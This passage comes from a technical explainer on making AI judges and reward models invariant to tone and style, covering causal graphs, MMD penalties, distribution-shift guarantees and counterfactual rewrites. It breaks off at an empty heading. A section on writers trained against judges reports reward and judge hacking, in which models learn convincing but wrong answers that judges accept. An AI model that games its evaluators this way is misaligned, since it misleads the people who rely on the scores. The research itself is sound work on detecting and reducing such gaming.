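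Both signatures were already known in fairness research, where Z is a protected characteristic such as sex or race. f(X) ⊥ Z is called demographic parity, which for a lender would mean approving the same share of men and women. Independence given Y is called equalised odds, which would mean approving the same share of men and women among those who go on to repay, and likewise among those who don't.

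### What the wrong choice costs

If 70 of 100 confident arguments and 30 of 100 plain ones are correct, a perfect judge accepts 70% of the confident arguments and 30% of the plain ones. Tone makes no difference given truth, because the judge accepts every correct argument and rejects every wrong one in either tone. The judge therefore meets the signature for known answers but fails the one for votes.

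Suppose a developer chooses the wrong graph and forces both pass rates to 50%. The judge must then reject at least 20 correct confident arguments and accept at least 20 wrong plain ones, which is at least 20 points of error in each group. No other common pass rate lowers the combined error. If the rate is p%, with p between 30 and 70, the errors are at least 70 − p points among the confident arguments and p − 30 among the plain ones, and these minimums always add up to 40.

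The opposite mistake also does harm. Suppose one forum has generous voters and members who write confidently, while another has strict voters and members who write plainly. Half of the arguments in each forum are good, and an invariant judge accepts exactly the good ones.

| | Confident, generous forum | Plain, strict forum |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments with a favourable vote | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
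| Poor arguments with a favourable vote | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Judge accepts, among all arguments | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Judge accepts, among those with a favourable vote | 50 of 75 (67%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

The forum is a common cause of tone and votes, so the correct signature is a comparison of all the arguments, and the judge passes it. A developer who compared only arguments with the same vote would see 67% against 100% and conclude that the judge penalises confidence, but training the judge to close that gap would make it worse.

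Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose learning the causal graph from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals. Their method weighs three candidate constraints during training and shifts towards the one that the model can satisfy while still predicting well. It identified the right structure in simulated data, but it leaves two problems for judges. The environment that data came from is a different variable from tone, and a judge may be invariant to one and not the other. A drop in accuracy also doesn't reliably show that a constraint is wrong, because the correct constraint can lower accuracy too, by removing a clue that happened to work in the training data. The analyst therefore still has to know where the labels came from.

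### Turning a signature into a penalty

To train a judge towards a signature, a developer needs a number that measures how far the judge is from satisfying it. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It applies many different functions to the scores and finds the one whose average differs most between the two groups:

MMD(P, Q) = max over g of (average of g under P − average of g under Q),

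where g ranges over a fixed family of smooth functions.

This detects differences that mean scores miss. In the earlier example, scores of 7, 7, 8 and 8 became 5, 9, 6 and 10, and both sets average 7.5. The squared distance from 7.5 averages 0.25 for the plain scores and 4.25 for the confident ones, so a function of that shape reveals the difference. With a rich enough family of functions, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

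Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. A kernel, which is a formula for how similar two scores are, gives the answer directly:

MMD² = (average similarity of two confident scores) + (average similarity of two plain scores) − 2 × (average similarity of a confident and a plain score).

If the two groups have the same distribution, scores are as similar across the groups as within them, and the terms cancel.

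For the signature without conditioning, the penalty is the MMD between the scores of all confident arguments and those of all plain ones. Veitch and colleagues call this marginal regularisation. Their conditional regularisation computes one MMD among the correct arguments and another among the wrong ones, and adds them. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. An attribute with many values, such as length, needs an extra step. Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by length and add up the MMD over all pairs of bins. At no point does the method require the same text in two versions, which made it attractive when rewrites were hard to produce.

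### The stress tests of 2021

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a small language model by today's standards, with Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They needed a presentation attribute that they could reverse exactly, so they invented one. They set Z for each review by coin toss and added a meaningless ending to common words such as "the", which became "thexxxxx" for one value of Z and "theyyyyy" for the other. The target, Y, was whether the reviewer had given a high rating, which makes the task anti-causal. They selected reviews so that Z and Y matched in only 30% of the training data, which meant a model could use the endings to help predict the rating.

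At test time they swapped the endings and counted how often the predicted label flipped. The conditional penalty, which matches the anti-causal graph, reduced flips to 1.4%. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties also made the model much less accurate, as the example with 70% and 30% would suggest.

A more natural experiment used the sentiment of a review as Z. In the causal task, the model predicted whether readers had found the review helpful, and in the anti-causal task, it predicted whether the product was in the "Clothing" category, which affects what a reviewer writes. The researchers made test pairs by exchanging positive and negative adjectives from two fixed lists, a crude edit that changes only the sentiment those adjectives carry. In each task, the penalty that matched the graph made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the clothing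 task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive.

The arithmetic above may explain that last result, which seems odd for a penalty meant to remove an influence. A judge can equalise pass rates of 70% and 30% by applying a stricter standard to confident arguments and a looser one to plain ones. To do that, it has to take tone into account, which the developer wanted to prevent.

### A judge can pass and still flip every time

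In these experiments a smaller penalty usually came with fewer flips, but this isn't guaranteed. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their signatures are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. A signature describes groups of texts, so a model can satisfy it and still violate invariance on individual texts. An analyst can also miss a dependence on values of Z that don't appear in the data, or on a common cause of tone and text that the graph omits.

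Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a judge with two possible verdicts, no set of independences bounds the share of texts whose verdict stays the same. Their proof uses a case with only two binary variables, which here can be tone and verdict. Each argument then belongs to one of four types, according to the verdict the judge would give it in each tone. The counts below describe two judges and 100 arguments.

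| Type of argument | Judge that never flips | Judge that always flips |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in both tones | 50 | 0 |
| Rejected in both tones | 50 | 0 |
| Accepted only when confident | 0 | 50 |
| Accepted only when plain | 0 | 50 |
| **Accepted if all are confident** | **50** | **50** |
| **Accepted if all are plain** | **50** | **50** |

If a coin toss sets each argument's tone, both judges will pass about half of the confident arguments and half of the plain ones, so we can't distinguish them by collecting more data of this kind. Mixtures of the two judges fit the data just as well, so the true share of flips could be anything from 0% to 100%.

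The pass rate of 50% is the worst case. When a judge accepts a share a of the arguments in either tone, the formulas of Fawkes and Evans imply that the share of flips can be no higher than

2 × min(a, 1 − a).

A judge that accepts 90% of correct arguments in both tones rejects 10% of them in each, so it can flip on at most 20%, which happens if it rejects a different tenth each time. The truth-tracking judge also accepted 15% of the wrong arguments, so it can flip on at most 30% of those. With 60% of all arguments correct, its overall limit is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%. Data with known answers therefore set a tighter limit for an accurate judge than for a poor one, provided that the anti-causal graph is right. The independence alone would not give this limit without the pass rates. A judge that gives numerical scores may have no useful limit, since every score can change while the distribution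 stays the same.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. Roughly, a model drawn at random from those that fit would have zero probability of being exactly invariant. In the table, exact invariance would require the number of arguments accepted in both tones to be 50, its maximum. This result is a strong reason not to infer invariance from a signature, but a weaker reason to give up the penalty, because training does not draw models at random and even a judge that flips on 1% of arguments fails to be exactly invariant. The flip rate of 1.4% in the 2021 experiment shows that the penalty can work well in a favourable setting.

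The theorem mentioned earlier, that an invariant function can almost never use a variable that Z affects, has a similar proof. For any given function, invariance amounts to a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the causal model, and unless the polynomial is zero everywhere, it is nonzero for almost all values of those probabilities. Someone who learns from ordinary data can therefore hardly do better than to find the variables that Z does not affect and use only those.

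How much the theorem restricts a judge depends on what counts as a variable. Suppose each variable is the word at a given position in an argument. Adding an opening sentence such as "There is no doubt whatever about this" moves every later word to a new position, so tone affects all the variables, and the theorem would allow only judges that always give the same verdict. But the reasons are still in the text, and a judge that reads for meaning can find them in any position. The theorem applies better to judges that receive only coarse measurements, such as word count and average sentence length. If tone changes both, a score calculated from them will almost never stay the same.

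### Why pairs are better when the judge can answer

An auditor who can query the judge can detect flips directly by showing it the same argument in both tones, rather than inferring them from pass rates. A single pair is enough to distinguish the two judges in the table. If a judge flips on 20% of arguments, 30 randomly chosen pairs have a 99.9% chance of including at least one flip (1 − 0.8³⁰).

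An auditor who uses pairs also doesn't have to choose between graphs. The comparison is the same whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text, and it needs no labels. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, also say that the right penalty depends on the causal direction, but their own method compares matched prompts. They made about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a mention of race or gender.

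Demir and colleagues also point out a problem that particularly affects signatures for reward models. Developers usually train these models on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would change none of those comparisons, so training does not fix a common scale across prompts. If confident arguments cluster on certain questions, their average reward may differ from that of plain arguments for this reason alone. Two versions of one argument answer the same question, so any such constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

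An auditor can record more than flips. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that keeps the prompt and the rejected answer fixed and rewrites the preferred answer to remove features such as formatting, wordiness or tone. The test measures how much the gap between the two rewards changes, and whether the preferred answer now gets a lower reward than the rejected one.

Testing with pairs also requires assuming that the rewrite changes only the attribute in question. People can check this by reading the two versions side by side, whereas a hidden common cause of tone and truth may be undetectable in the data. Signatures are still useful when an auditor cannot ask the judge again, as with archived verdicts or human judges who would remember the first version. A judge that fails the right signature is not invariant if the graph is correct, but a judge that passes may still change its verdict with the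 tone.

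## What an invariant judge is guaranteed to do on new data

Tone may be a clue to truth in the training data but not on another website or after a chatbot has learned to sound confident. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for some changes of this kind, the judge with the lowest error on the training data among invariant judges also has the lowest error among them on the new data.

### Which changes the guarantee covers

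Veitch and colleagues call two data sets causally compatible if both follow the same causal graph, the target Y is equally common in both, and they differ only in the confounding or selection that links Y with Z. For example, books may be rare among the reviewed products in training but common once the judge is in use, or a site that listed only films with many reviews may start to list them all. The mechanisms in the graph must stay the same, so writers arguing for a true conclusion must still find good reasons as often as before.

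Selection alone can reverse the correlation between tone and truth. Suppose that half of 1,000 arguments are true, and that tone agrees with truth in 700 of the 1,000, which are either confident and true or plain and false. If an archive keeps all 300 of the other arguments but only 129 of the 700, tone will agree with truth in about 30% of the archive. The archive is causally compatible with the full set if selection depends only on truth and tone and the archive contains as many true arguments as false ones.

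Y has to be equally common in training and in use because a change in its rate causes errors even when tone is irrelevant. If half of the arguments are true in training but only a fifth are true in use, a judge will overrate arguments in every tone. Under the anti-causal graph, a developer who knows the new rate can correct for this by multiplying the judge's odds by the ratio of the new odds to the old. Here the odds of truth fall from 1:1 to 1:4, so the developer divides the judge's odds by 4. An argument that the judge rated 90% likely to be true (9:1) should get 69% (2.25:1).

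### Why the best invariant judge stays the best

The theorem measures error by squared error or cross-entropy, two standard penalties for inaccurate probabilities. It holds for any causally compatible data set if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The data follow the anti-causal graph.
- The data follow the causal graph, Y and Z have no common cause, and their association is purely spurious.
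- The data follow the causal graph without selection, the association is purely spurious, and the core of the text and the common cause have additive effects on Y.

An invariant judge can use only the core, so the best one reports the probability of Y given the core. The proof shows that this probability is the same in both data sets. In the anti-causal case it follows from Bayes' rule:

P(true | core) = P(core | true) × P(true) / P(core).

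The first factor is fixed because it describes the mechanism by which true arguments get their reasons. The definition of compatibility fixes P(true). The same reasoning applies to false arguments, so P(core) cannot change. The judge's error rate also stays the same, because the core and the truth are related as before.

Votes with a common cause need the extra assumption about additive effects. Suppose that members of an expert forum vote for 80% of good arguments and 20% of poor ones, while members of a prank forum do the reverse and also write more confidently. Favourable votes are equally common in both forums if half of the arguments in each are good. But a judge that learned from the expert forum would predict 80% of the votes on the prank forum wrongly, and nothing in its training data could have warned it. Veitch and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming

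Y = g(core) + h(U) + noise,

where U is the common cause. Under this assumption, a generous forum raises the chance of a favourable vote by the same number of points for good and poor arguments. Because Y is equally common in both data sets, the average of h(U) must be the same too, and so is the relation between the core and the vote. This is a demanding assumption about voters. An expert forum may differ from others mainly in how harshly it treats poor arguments, and then the effects are not additive.

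### A clue that turns misleading

Suppose tone matches truth 70% of the time in training and 30% in use, and half of the arguments are true in both. A judge can check the reasons in 600 of every 1,000 arguments and gets 90% of those right. It cannot follow the other 400, so without using tone it guesses and gets half of them right. The table shows how many of 1,000 arguments each of three judges gets right.

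| Judge | In training (70% agreement) | In use (30% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows tone only | 700 | 300 |
| Ignores tone | 740 | 740 |
| Uses tone only when it cannot check the reasons | 820 | 660 |

Ignoring tone lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points before the shift and raises it by 8 points after the shift. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see only the drop.

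If tone agrees with truth in a share p of cases, the judge in the last row has an accuracy of 0.54 + 0.4p, which equals the invariant judge's 0.74 when p is one half. The invariant judge is therefore more accurate only if tone agrees with truth in less than half of cases. A developer who knew that agreement would stay at or above 60% would do better to let the judge use tone, because that judge would still be right at least 78% of the time.

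*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that the loss in predictive performance from invariance depends entirely on how strongly the target and the attribute are related. In the example, the loss is zero at 50% agreement between tone and the correct label, and 26 points at 100%, where a judge that followed tone alone would always be right. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) gives conditions under which the invariant predictor is the most accurate predictor on new data. One set of conditions is that selection on the label biased the training data, the new data are free of selection, and the labels are equally common in both. No such simple condition exists when the training labels contain errors, as they would if annotators had mistaken confidence for truth.

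### When invariance is also the safest choice

A cautious developer may want the judge with the lowest worst-case error across causally compatible data sets. Veitch and colleagues prove that this judge is the best invariant judge if one of the theorem's three conditions holds, the association is purely spurious, and the training data have overlap. Overlap means that the confident arguments include both true and false ones, and so do the plain arguments.

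The proof starts with a judge that uses tone and beats the invariant judge in training. There must be some combinations of tone and truth on which that judge does better than the invariant one, and the proof builds a new data set from arguments in the same tones with the opposite truth values. Overlap ensures that such arguments exist, so selection could produce this data set. The judge that uses tone does worse on it than the invariant judge. In the example, the worst data set contains only confident false arguments and plain true ones. The judge that sometimes uses tone is then right 54% of the time, while the invariant judge is still right 74% of the time. If every confident argument in training had been true, overlap would have failed, and selection could not have produced the confident false arguments.

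Without a purely spurious association, an invariant judge may have to ignore a clue that is reliable in every dataset. Suppose writers cite a checkable source only when they are both confident and right. A citation then proves the conclusion is true, however tone and truth are associated in the data. But the same argument written in a plain tone would have no citation, so an invariant judge cannot use the citation. Veitch and colleagues give a counterexample of this form, in which the text indicates only whether Y and Z are both 1. The best invariant predictor gives every text the same score, and a predictor that uses the signal always does better.

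Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) state a similar result for plain accuracy in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. They assume an anti-causal graph without a shared part and a core that a model can recover from the text. Under these assumptions, the best classifier on data where Z is evenly spread and unrelated to Y has the lowest worst-case error, and its error is the same in every compatible data set. A developer could therefore balance the training data, for instance by adding a version of each text in every tone.

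### The shift experiments of 2021

Veitch and colleagues tested the theorem on the Amazon reviews described earlier, where Z was a review's sentiment and Y was either its helpfulness or the product's category. They trained models on data where Y and Z matched in 30% of cases, then measured accuracy on test sets with other match rates, keeping Y balanced so that all the sets were causally compatible.

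BERT models without a penalty became much less accurate as the rate of matching rose, and at 80% matching they did worse than chance on the helpfulness task. Models with the penalty that suited the causal graph were the most robust on both tasks but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, as the example above suggests.

A further test used MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. Their contradictions often contained words such as "not". Veitch and colleagues grouped the pairs by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation word, then measured accuracy in the worst-performing group. The conditional penalty raised that accuracy considerably and lowered overall accuracy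 only slightly, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. These results are evidence about robustness to a shift, but negation is a poor model for tone because a judge must not ignore negation.

### Later tests

Researchers still run such tests mainly on small models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used BERT for MNLI. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) nearly repeats the 2021 design with reward models, also built on BERT. In its training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right" tended to accompany correct answers, and the strength of that link varied across the test sets. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, slightly below the 49% of a model that gave random scores.

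Larger models do not always fail in this way. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on data where a misleading pattern appeared in 10% or 90% of examples. The models often did worse when it appeared in 90%, but not on every task.

Wang and colleagues attached "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. They trained reward models on this data with the marginal and conditional penalties, then trained a writer, Llama-3 8B, against each reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the trained writer used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers to 92.67% of test prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%. They had derived the marginal penalty from their graph of human preferences,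 but in this data set an answer's correctness determined how likely it was to get the phrase. This resembles the anti-causal graph and may explain why the conditional penalty did better.

Their results on film reviews were the opposite. The writer classified about 74% of reviews correctly after training with the ordinary reward model, about 88% with the marginal penalty, and only about 59% with the conditional one. In theory, the conditional penalty should again be the better choice, because a reviewer's opinion causes the text of the review. Evidently, a penalty that is suitable in theory can still do harm in practice, perhaps in this case because it was too strong.

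Other work splits the test data by whether style helps or misleads. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted the training pairs of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the part of a benchmark where style favors the wrong answer, and its overall accuracy did not fall. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that gains where style misleads commonly come with losses where it helps. The paper's own method improved accuracy where length and exclamation marks misled the judge, and overall accuracy did not fall. These results fit the arithmetic above, but neither study trained its models to be counterfactually invariant, so the results test the theorem only indirectly.

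### Training on rewrites instead of a penalty

Feder and colleagues balanced their training data by rewriting it. Their main example was hospital notes, where a caregiver's writing style can predict a diagnosis only because the hospital sends certain patients to certain caregivers. They used notes about similar patients to estimate what each patient's note would have looked like if another caregiver had written it, and kept the diagnosis unchanged. On notes from other hospitals, this raised a classifier's precision by more than 7 percentage points and its recall by more than 8.

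Another test used restaurant reviews with an artificially strong link between mentioning food and giving a high or low rating. A simple classifier was right 64% of the time on these reviews, and 75% of the time when its training data included rewrites with food mentions added or removed. On the original data, the rewrites made almost no difference (85% without them and 84% with them). Adding examples that a language model produced without causal guidance lowered accuracy to 62% on the altered data and 80% on the original, so the benefit of the rewrites did not come simply from having more text.

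Feder and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

error on balanced data ≤ error on the rewritten data + sampling error + average distance of the rewrites from the true counterfactuals + λ,

where λ disappears as the rewrites improve. Poor rewrites therefore weaken the guarantee. In simulations they also lowered accuracy when Y and Z were strongly linked, but they had to be very poor before reweighting the original examples worked better.

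### Stable does not mean accurate

The invariant judge in the example is right 74% of the time before and after the shift, but it would be equally stable if it were right only 55% of the time. The theorem compares invariant judges only with one another, so it doesn't show whether the best of them understands the arguments. It also applies to the invariant judge with the lowest possible error, and training with a penalty only approximates that judge.

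The guarantee also doesn't extend to attributes left out of Z. A judge that is invariant to tone may still favour long answers. It may also favour text in the style of language models that were common in its training data, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests for reward models. If the link between that style and quality changes, the judge's accuracy can fall even though it ignores tone perfectly.

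### When a writer trains against the judge

Causal compatibility allows a filter that depends on truth and tone. Training a writer against a judge acts as a different filter, because it favours whatever the judge accepts, and an invariant judge decides by the core. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising departures from the original writer. With this objective, the best possible writer gives each answer a probability proportional to

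original probability × exp(reward / β),

where a smaller β means stronger pressure to score well.

An invariant judge gives the plain and confident versions of an argument the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, and training does not favor the confident version over the plain one. This protection follows from the definition of invariance and needs no theorem about new data. A judge that only satisfies an independence signature does not provide it, because the writer can learn which tone scores better for each argument.

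The formula applies equally to true and false arguments that the judge finds convincing. If the 1,000 arguments in the example are equally likely drafts, and the invariant judge gives each accepted draft 2 points more than each rejected one, then training with β = 1 makes each accepted draft about 7.4 times as likely as each rejected one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that are true | 50% | 68% |
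| Arguments that the judge accepts | 50% | 88% |
| False arguments that the judge accepts | 26% | 72% |

The writer has improved, but the judge now accepts most of its false arguments, and the acceptance rate exceeds the share of true arguments by 20 percentage points. A larger share of the writer's arguments are true, and the false ones have more convincing reasons than before. Each of these changes breaks causal compatibility, although neither involves tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models in general, that accurate predictions on the training data do not guarantee good behaviour on an optimised writer's answers.

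The problem can be worse than this example suggests when the writer discovers new kinds of convincing error. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without a key, and train on the results. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. These answers were shorter than before and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. A judge that ignored length and formatting would probably have accepted them too.

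Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. The gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate writer has less room to exploit the judge. When the model reasoned normally and was right about 84% of the time, the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was grading.

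An audit of the judge alone may not predict which weakness a writer will find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that the weakness a writer exploits first depends on both how often the writer produces a pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a trend for writers to exploit weaker judges sooner.

The same problem arises when people respond to decision rules. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) treats their response as an intervention on the features the rule uses. If an employer favours applicants who contribute to open-source software, applicants will contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes them better engineers, and gaming if it changes only the employer's prediction. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage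 improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the features. An invariant judge removes the reward for gaming through tone, but a writer may still find it easier to make a false argument convincing than to find the true answer.

### Pressure moves to other attributes

Removing the reward for one attribute can also increase a writer's use of another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a penalty on long answers. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained the model without the penalty. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. Invariance might have a milder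 effect, because an invariant judge would be indifferent to length, while the penalty favours short answers.

An audit on a fixed set of answers can miss this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that have the same judge, correction and audit data and differ only in the original writer. In the first case, the correction succeeds. In the second, it succeeds but also shifts pressure to another attribute. In the third, that shift outweighs any benefit, and in the fourth, the correction removes useful information. No score calculated from the audit data can distinguish these cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

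Researchers can tell them apart by training one writer against the original judge and another against the corrected one, then comparing the writers' answers on true quality and on every attribute that should not matter. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a different starting model. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with this evidence. Even a clean result would cover only the measured attributes.

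## Making pairs that differ only in presentation

An auditor who shows a judge the same argument in two tones needs the versions to differ only in tone. Language models that rewrite a text usually change other things too, such as its spelling or level of detail. If these off-target changes affect the verdict, the auditor may mistake their effect for an effect of tone. Careful editing and checking remove some off-target changes, and a method called RATE can cancel the average effect of others.

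### Choosing the edit

The auditor first defines the attribute as a specific edit, such as adding or removing phrases of certainty. The attribute also has to make sense for each text. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of chatbot answers and then change it back. One answer was a neutral question about how the user wanted to fold clothes, which GPT-4o turned into a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A text like this has no sentiment to reverse, so the auditor should leave it out.

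A program can make the simplest edits, such as putting "There is no doubt whatever about this" in front of every argument. This takes almost no effort, leaves the original words unchanged, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But it tests only one way of sounding confident, and a judge might ignore that sentence while rewarding confidence expressed in other words. A fixed edit can also clash with the rest of the text. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) gives the example of a review that describes a trackpad as "nice and smooth". Replacing "nice" with "poor" produces "poor and smooth", which is still half positive. Similarly, adding "certainly" to an argument that also contains "perhaps" makes it muddled rather than confident.

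A language model can cheaply adapt the whole text to the new tone. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. However, nobody controls exactly which words the model changes. A careful human editor makes fewer unwanted changes but costs far more per text.

### Instructing the editor

Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to adjust the attribute but "change *nothing* else". When the text was a question, the model often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to answer. They recommend reading a batch of rewrites, revising the instruction and trying again.

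Asking for the smallest possible change can produce a change that is too small. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models had to alter an input so that their own prediction would change. On data about people's incomes, 97% of the alterations changed the prediction when the models could make alterations of any size, but only 36% did when the instruction asked for a minimal change. Changing a text's tone is a different task, but an editor told to change as little as possible may likewise leave the tone almost as it was.

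Dividing the work into steps helps. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports that doing so substantially improved edits meant to damage a paper's reasoning. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) first had a model find the exact words that expressed a feature, then had the editor work on those words. They compared this method with a direct instruction on 50 pairs of answers, and GPT-5-mini rated the rewrites from 1 to 10.

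| Method | Adding a feature | Removing a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Finding the words first | 9.60 | 9.32 |

GPT-5-mini had also written the rewrites, but a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave similar ratings. The new method also benefited from skipping features that did not clearly distinguish the two answers. The gap between adding and removing features matters for RATE, which relies on off-target changes being the same in both directions.

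### Checking that the substance survived

A program can compare some details of the two versions. Shin and Sala required each rewrite to keep every number and the same count of negations, add no web addresses, share enough words with the original, and stay within a set range of lengths. They acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee unchanged meaning. One rewrite that passed weakened a restaurant reviewer's praise from "I love the outside patio" to calling the patio "nice", even though the judges had to predict the reviewer's star rating. On a set of research papers, the rewrites failed the number check, so Shin and Sala used only mechanical edits there.

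Catching a change like the one from "love" to "nice" requires reading the text, which another model can do. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) has a model score both versions of a company's earnings call on qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and flag any invented figures. The auditor can then check whether only the intended quality changed. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use GPT-4o to make the edit. A program then checks that the unwanted feature is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the meaning is preserved. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with an explanation of what went wrong and a record of its earlier attempts.

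People should still read a sample of the pairs, because a checking model may miss the same problems as the editor. In the study by Chen and colleagues described earlier, human annotators noticed that padding such as "as is well known" adds a claim. The judge under test should not help choose the pairs, because it might reject exactly the pairs that would have changed its verdict.

Discarding failed rewrites skews the sample toward easy texts, because difficult texts fail more often. Suppose an auditor starts with 50 simple arguments and 50 technical ones, and 45 simple pairs and 15 technical pairs pass the checks. If the judge's verdict changes on 5% of simple arguments and 25% of technical ones, its flip rate would be 15% on the original hundred but only 10% on the 60 surviving pairs. An auditor who records how many texts of each kind failed can correct for this by giving the surviving technical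 pairs more weight.

### More than one counterfactual

A text may have more than one possible version with the attribute changed. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, imagine product reviewers of whom 90% are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers use a positive tone for products they like and a negative tone for those they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers use a positive tone for products they dislike and a neutral tone for those they like.

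Suppose an editor has to rewrite a positive review as if its author had held the opposite opinion. The editor will probably assume that the reviewer was being straightforward and write a negative version. If reviewers like half of the products, this guess is right for nine positive reviews in ten. The tenth is sarcastic, and its true counterfactual is neutral. A model trained on the editor's pairs learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but may still score neutral ones differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that pairs made by guessing the most likely context never impose more invariance than the definition requires, and in general impose less. They propose covering all the likely contexts instead.

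An audit can have the same gap. A plain argument could be made to sound confident in several ways, such as a blunt opening, words like "certainly" or a dismissive remark about doubters. If the auditor always uses the blunt opening, a judge could pass the test and still favour arguments that use the other two.

### Why length is hard to change alone

The length of a text equals the number of claims it makes multiplied by the average number of words per claim, so an editor who doubles the length must add claims, use more words per claim, or both. Adding claims changes the substance, while using more words per claim makes the text more diffuse, which readers may reasonably dislike.

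A rewrite often changes several things at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a bias towards long answers with two answers about exercise. The shorter one says in a single sentence that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one recommends at least 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, mentions the hormone cortisol, and says that people "may experience" the benefits. It therefore adds new facts, more technical language and a hedge, and a judge that prefers it may be responding to any of these.

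The auditor can avoid some of this confusion by adding only sentences that make no claim, as suggested earlier, but will then learn how the judge treats padding and little about how it treats detail.

### How RATE works

Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to estimate how much an attribute changes a reward model's score on average. They compare it with two simpler estimates.

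The naive estimate is the average score of the original texts that have the attribute, minus the average score of those that lack it. It requires no rewritten texts, but it includes the effect of anything else that tends to occur with the attribute.

The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with a rewrite that reverses the attribute. This keeps the topic and most of the content the same. But only the rewrite has passed through a language model, so anything the model tends to change, such as spelling, also differs between the two texts.

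RATE uses a language model to rewrite each text twice, first reversing the attribute and then restoring it. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original's. Since the model produced both rewrites, the other changes it tends to make should affect both scores equally.

Let r(y) be the score of text y, and let C(y) and P(y) be the model's confident and plain rewrites of it. RATE makes three estimates:

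- effect on texts with the attribute = average of r(C(P(y))) − r(P(y)) over the confident originals
- effect on texts without it = average of r(C(y)) − r(P(C(y))) over the plain originals
- effect on all texts = (n₁ × effect on texts with it + n₀ × effect on texts without it) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of confident and plain originals. All three estimates are positive if confidence raises the score.

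The first two can differ a great deal. Of the 200 arguments described earlier, 20 of the 100 confident ones and 60 of the 100 plain ones were wrong. If a confident tone adds 2 points to a wrong argument's score and nothing to a correct one's, the average effect is 0.4 points on the confident arguments, 1.2 on the plain ones and 0.8 on all of them. A developer who worries that a writer will learn to sound confident should look at the effect on plain arguments, because their tone is what would change.

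### A worked case with typing errors

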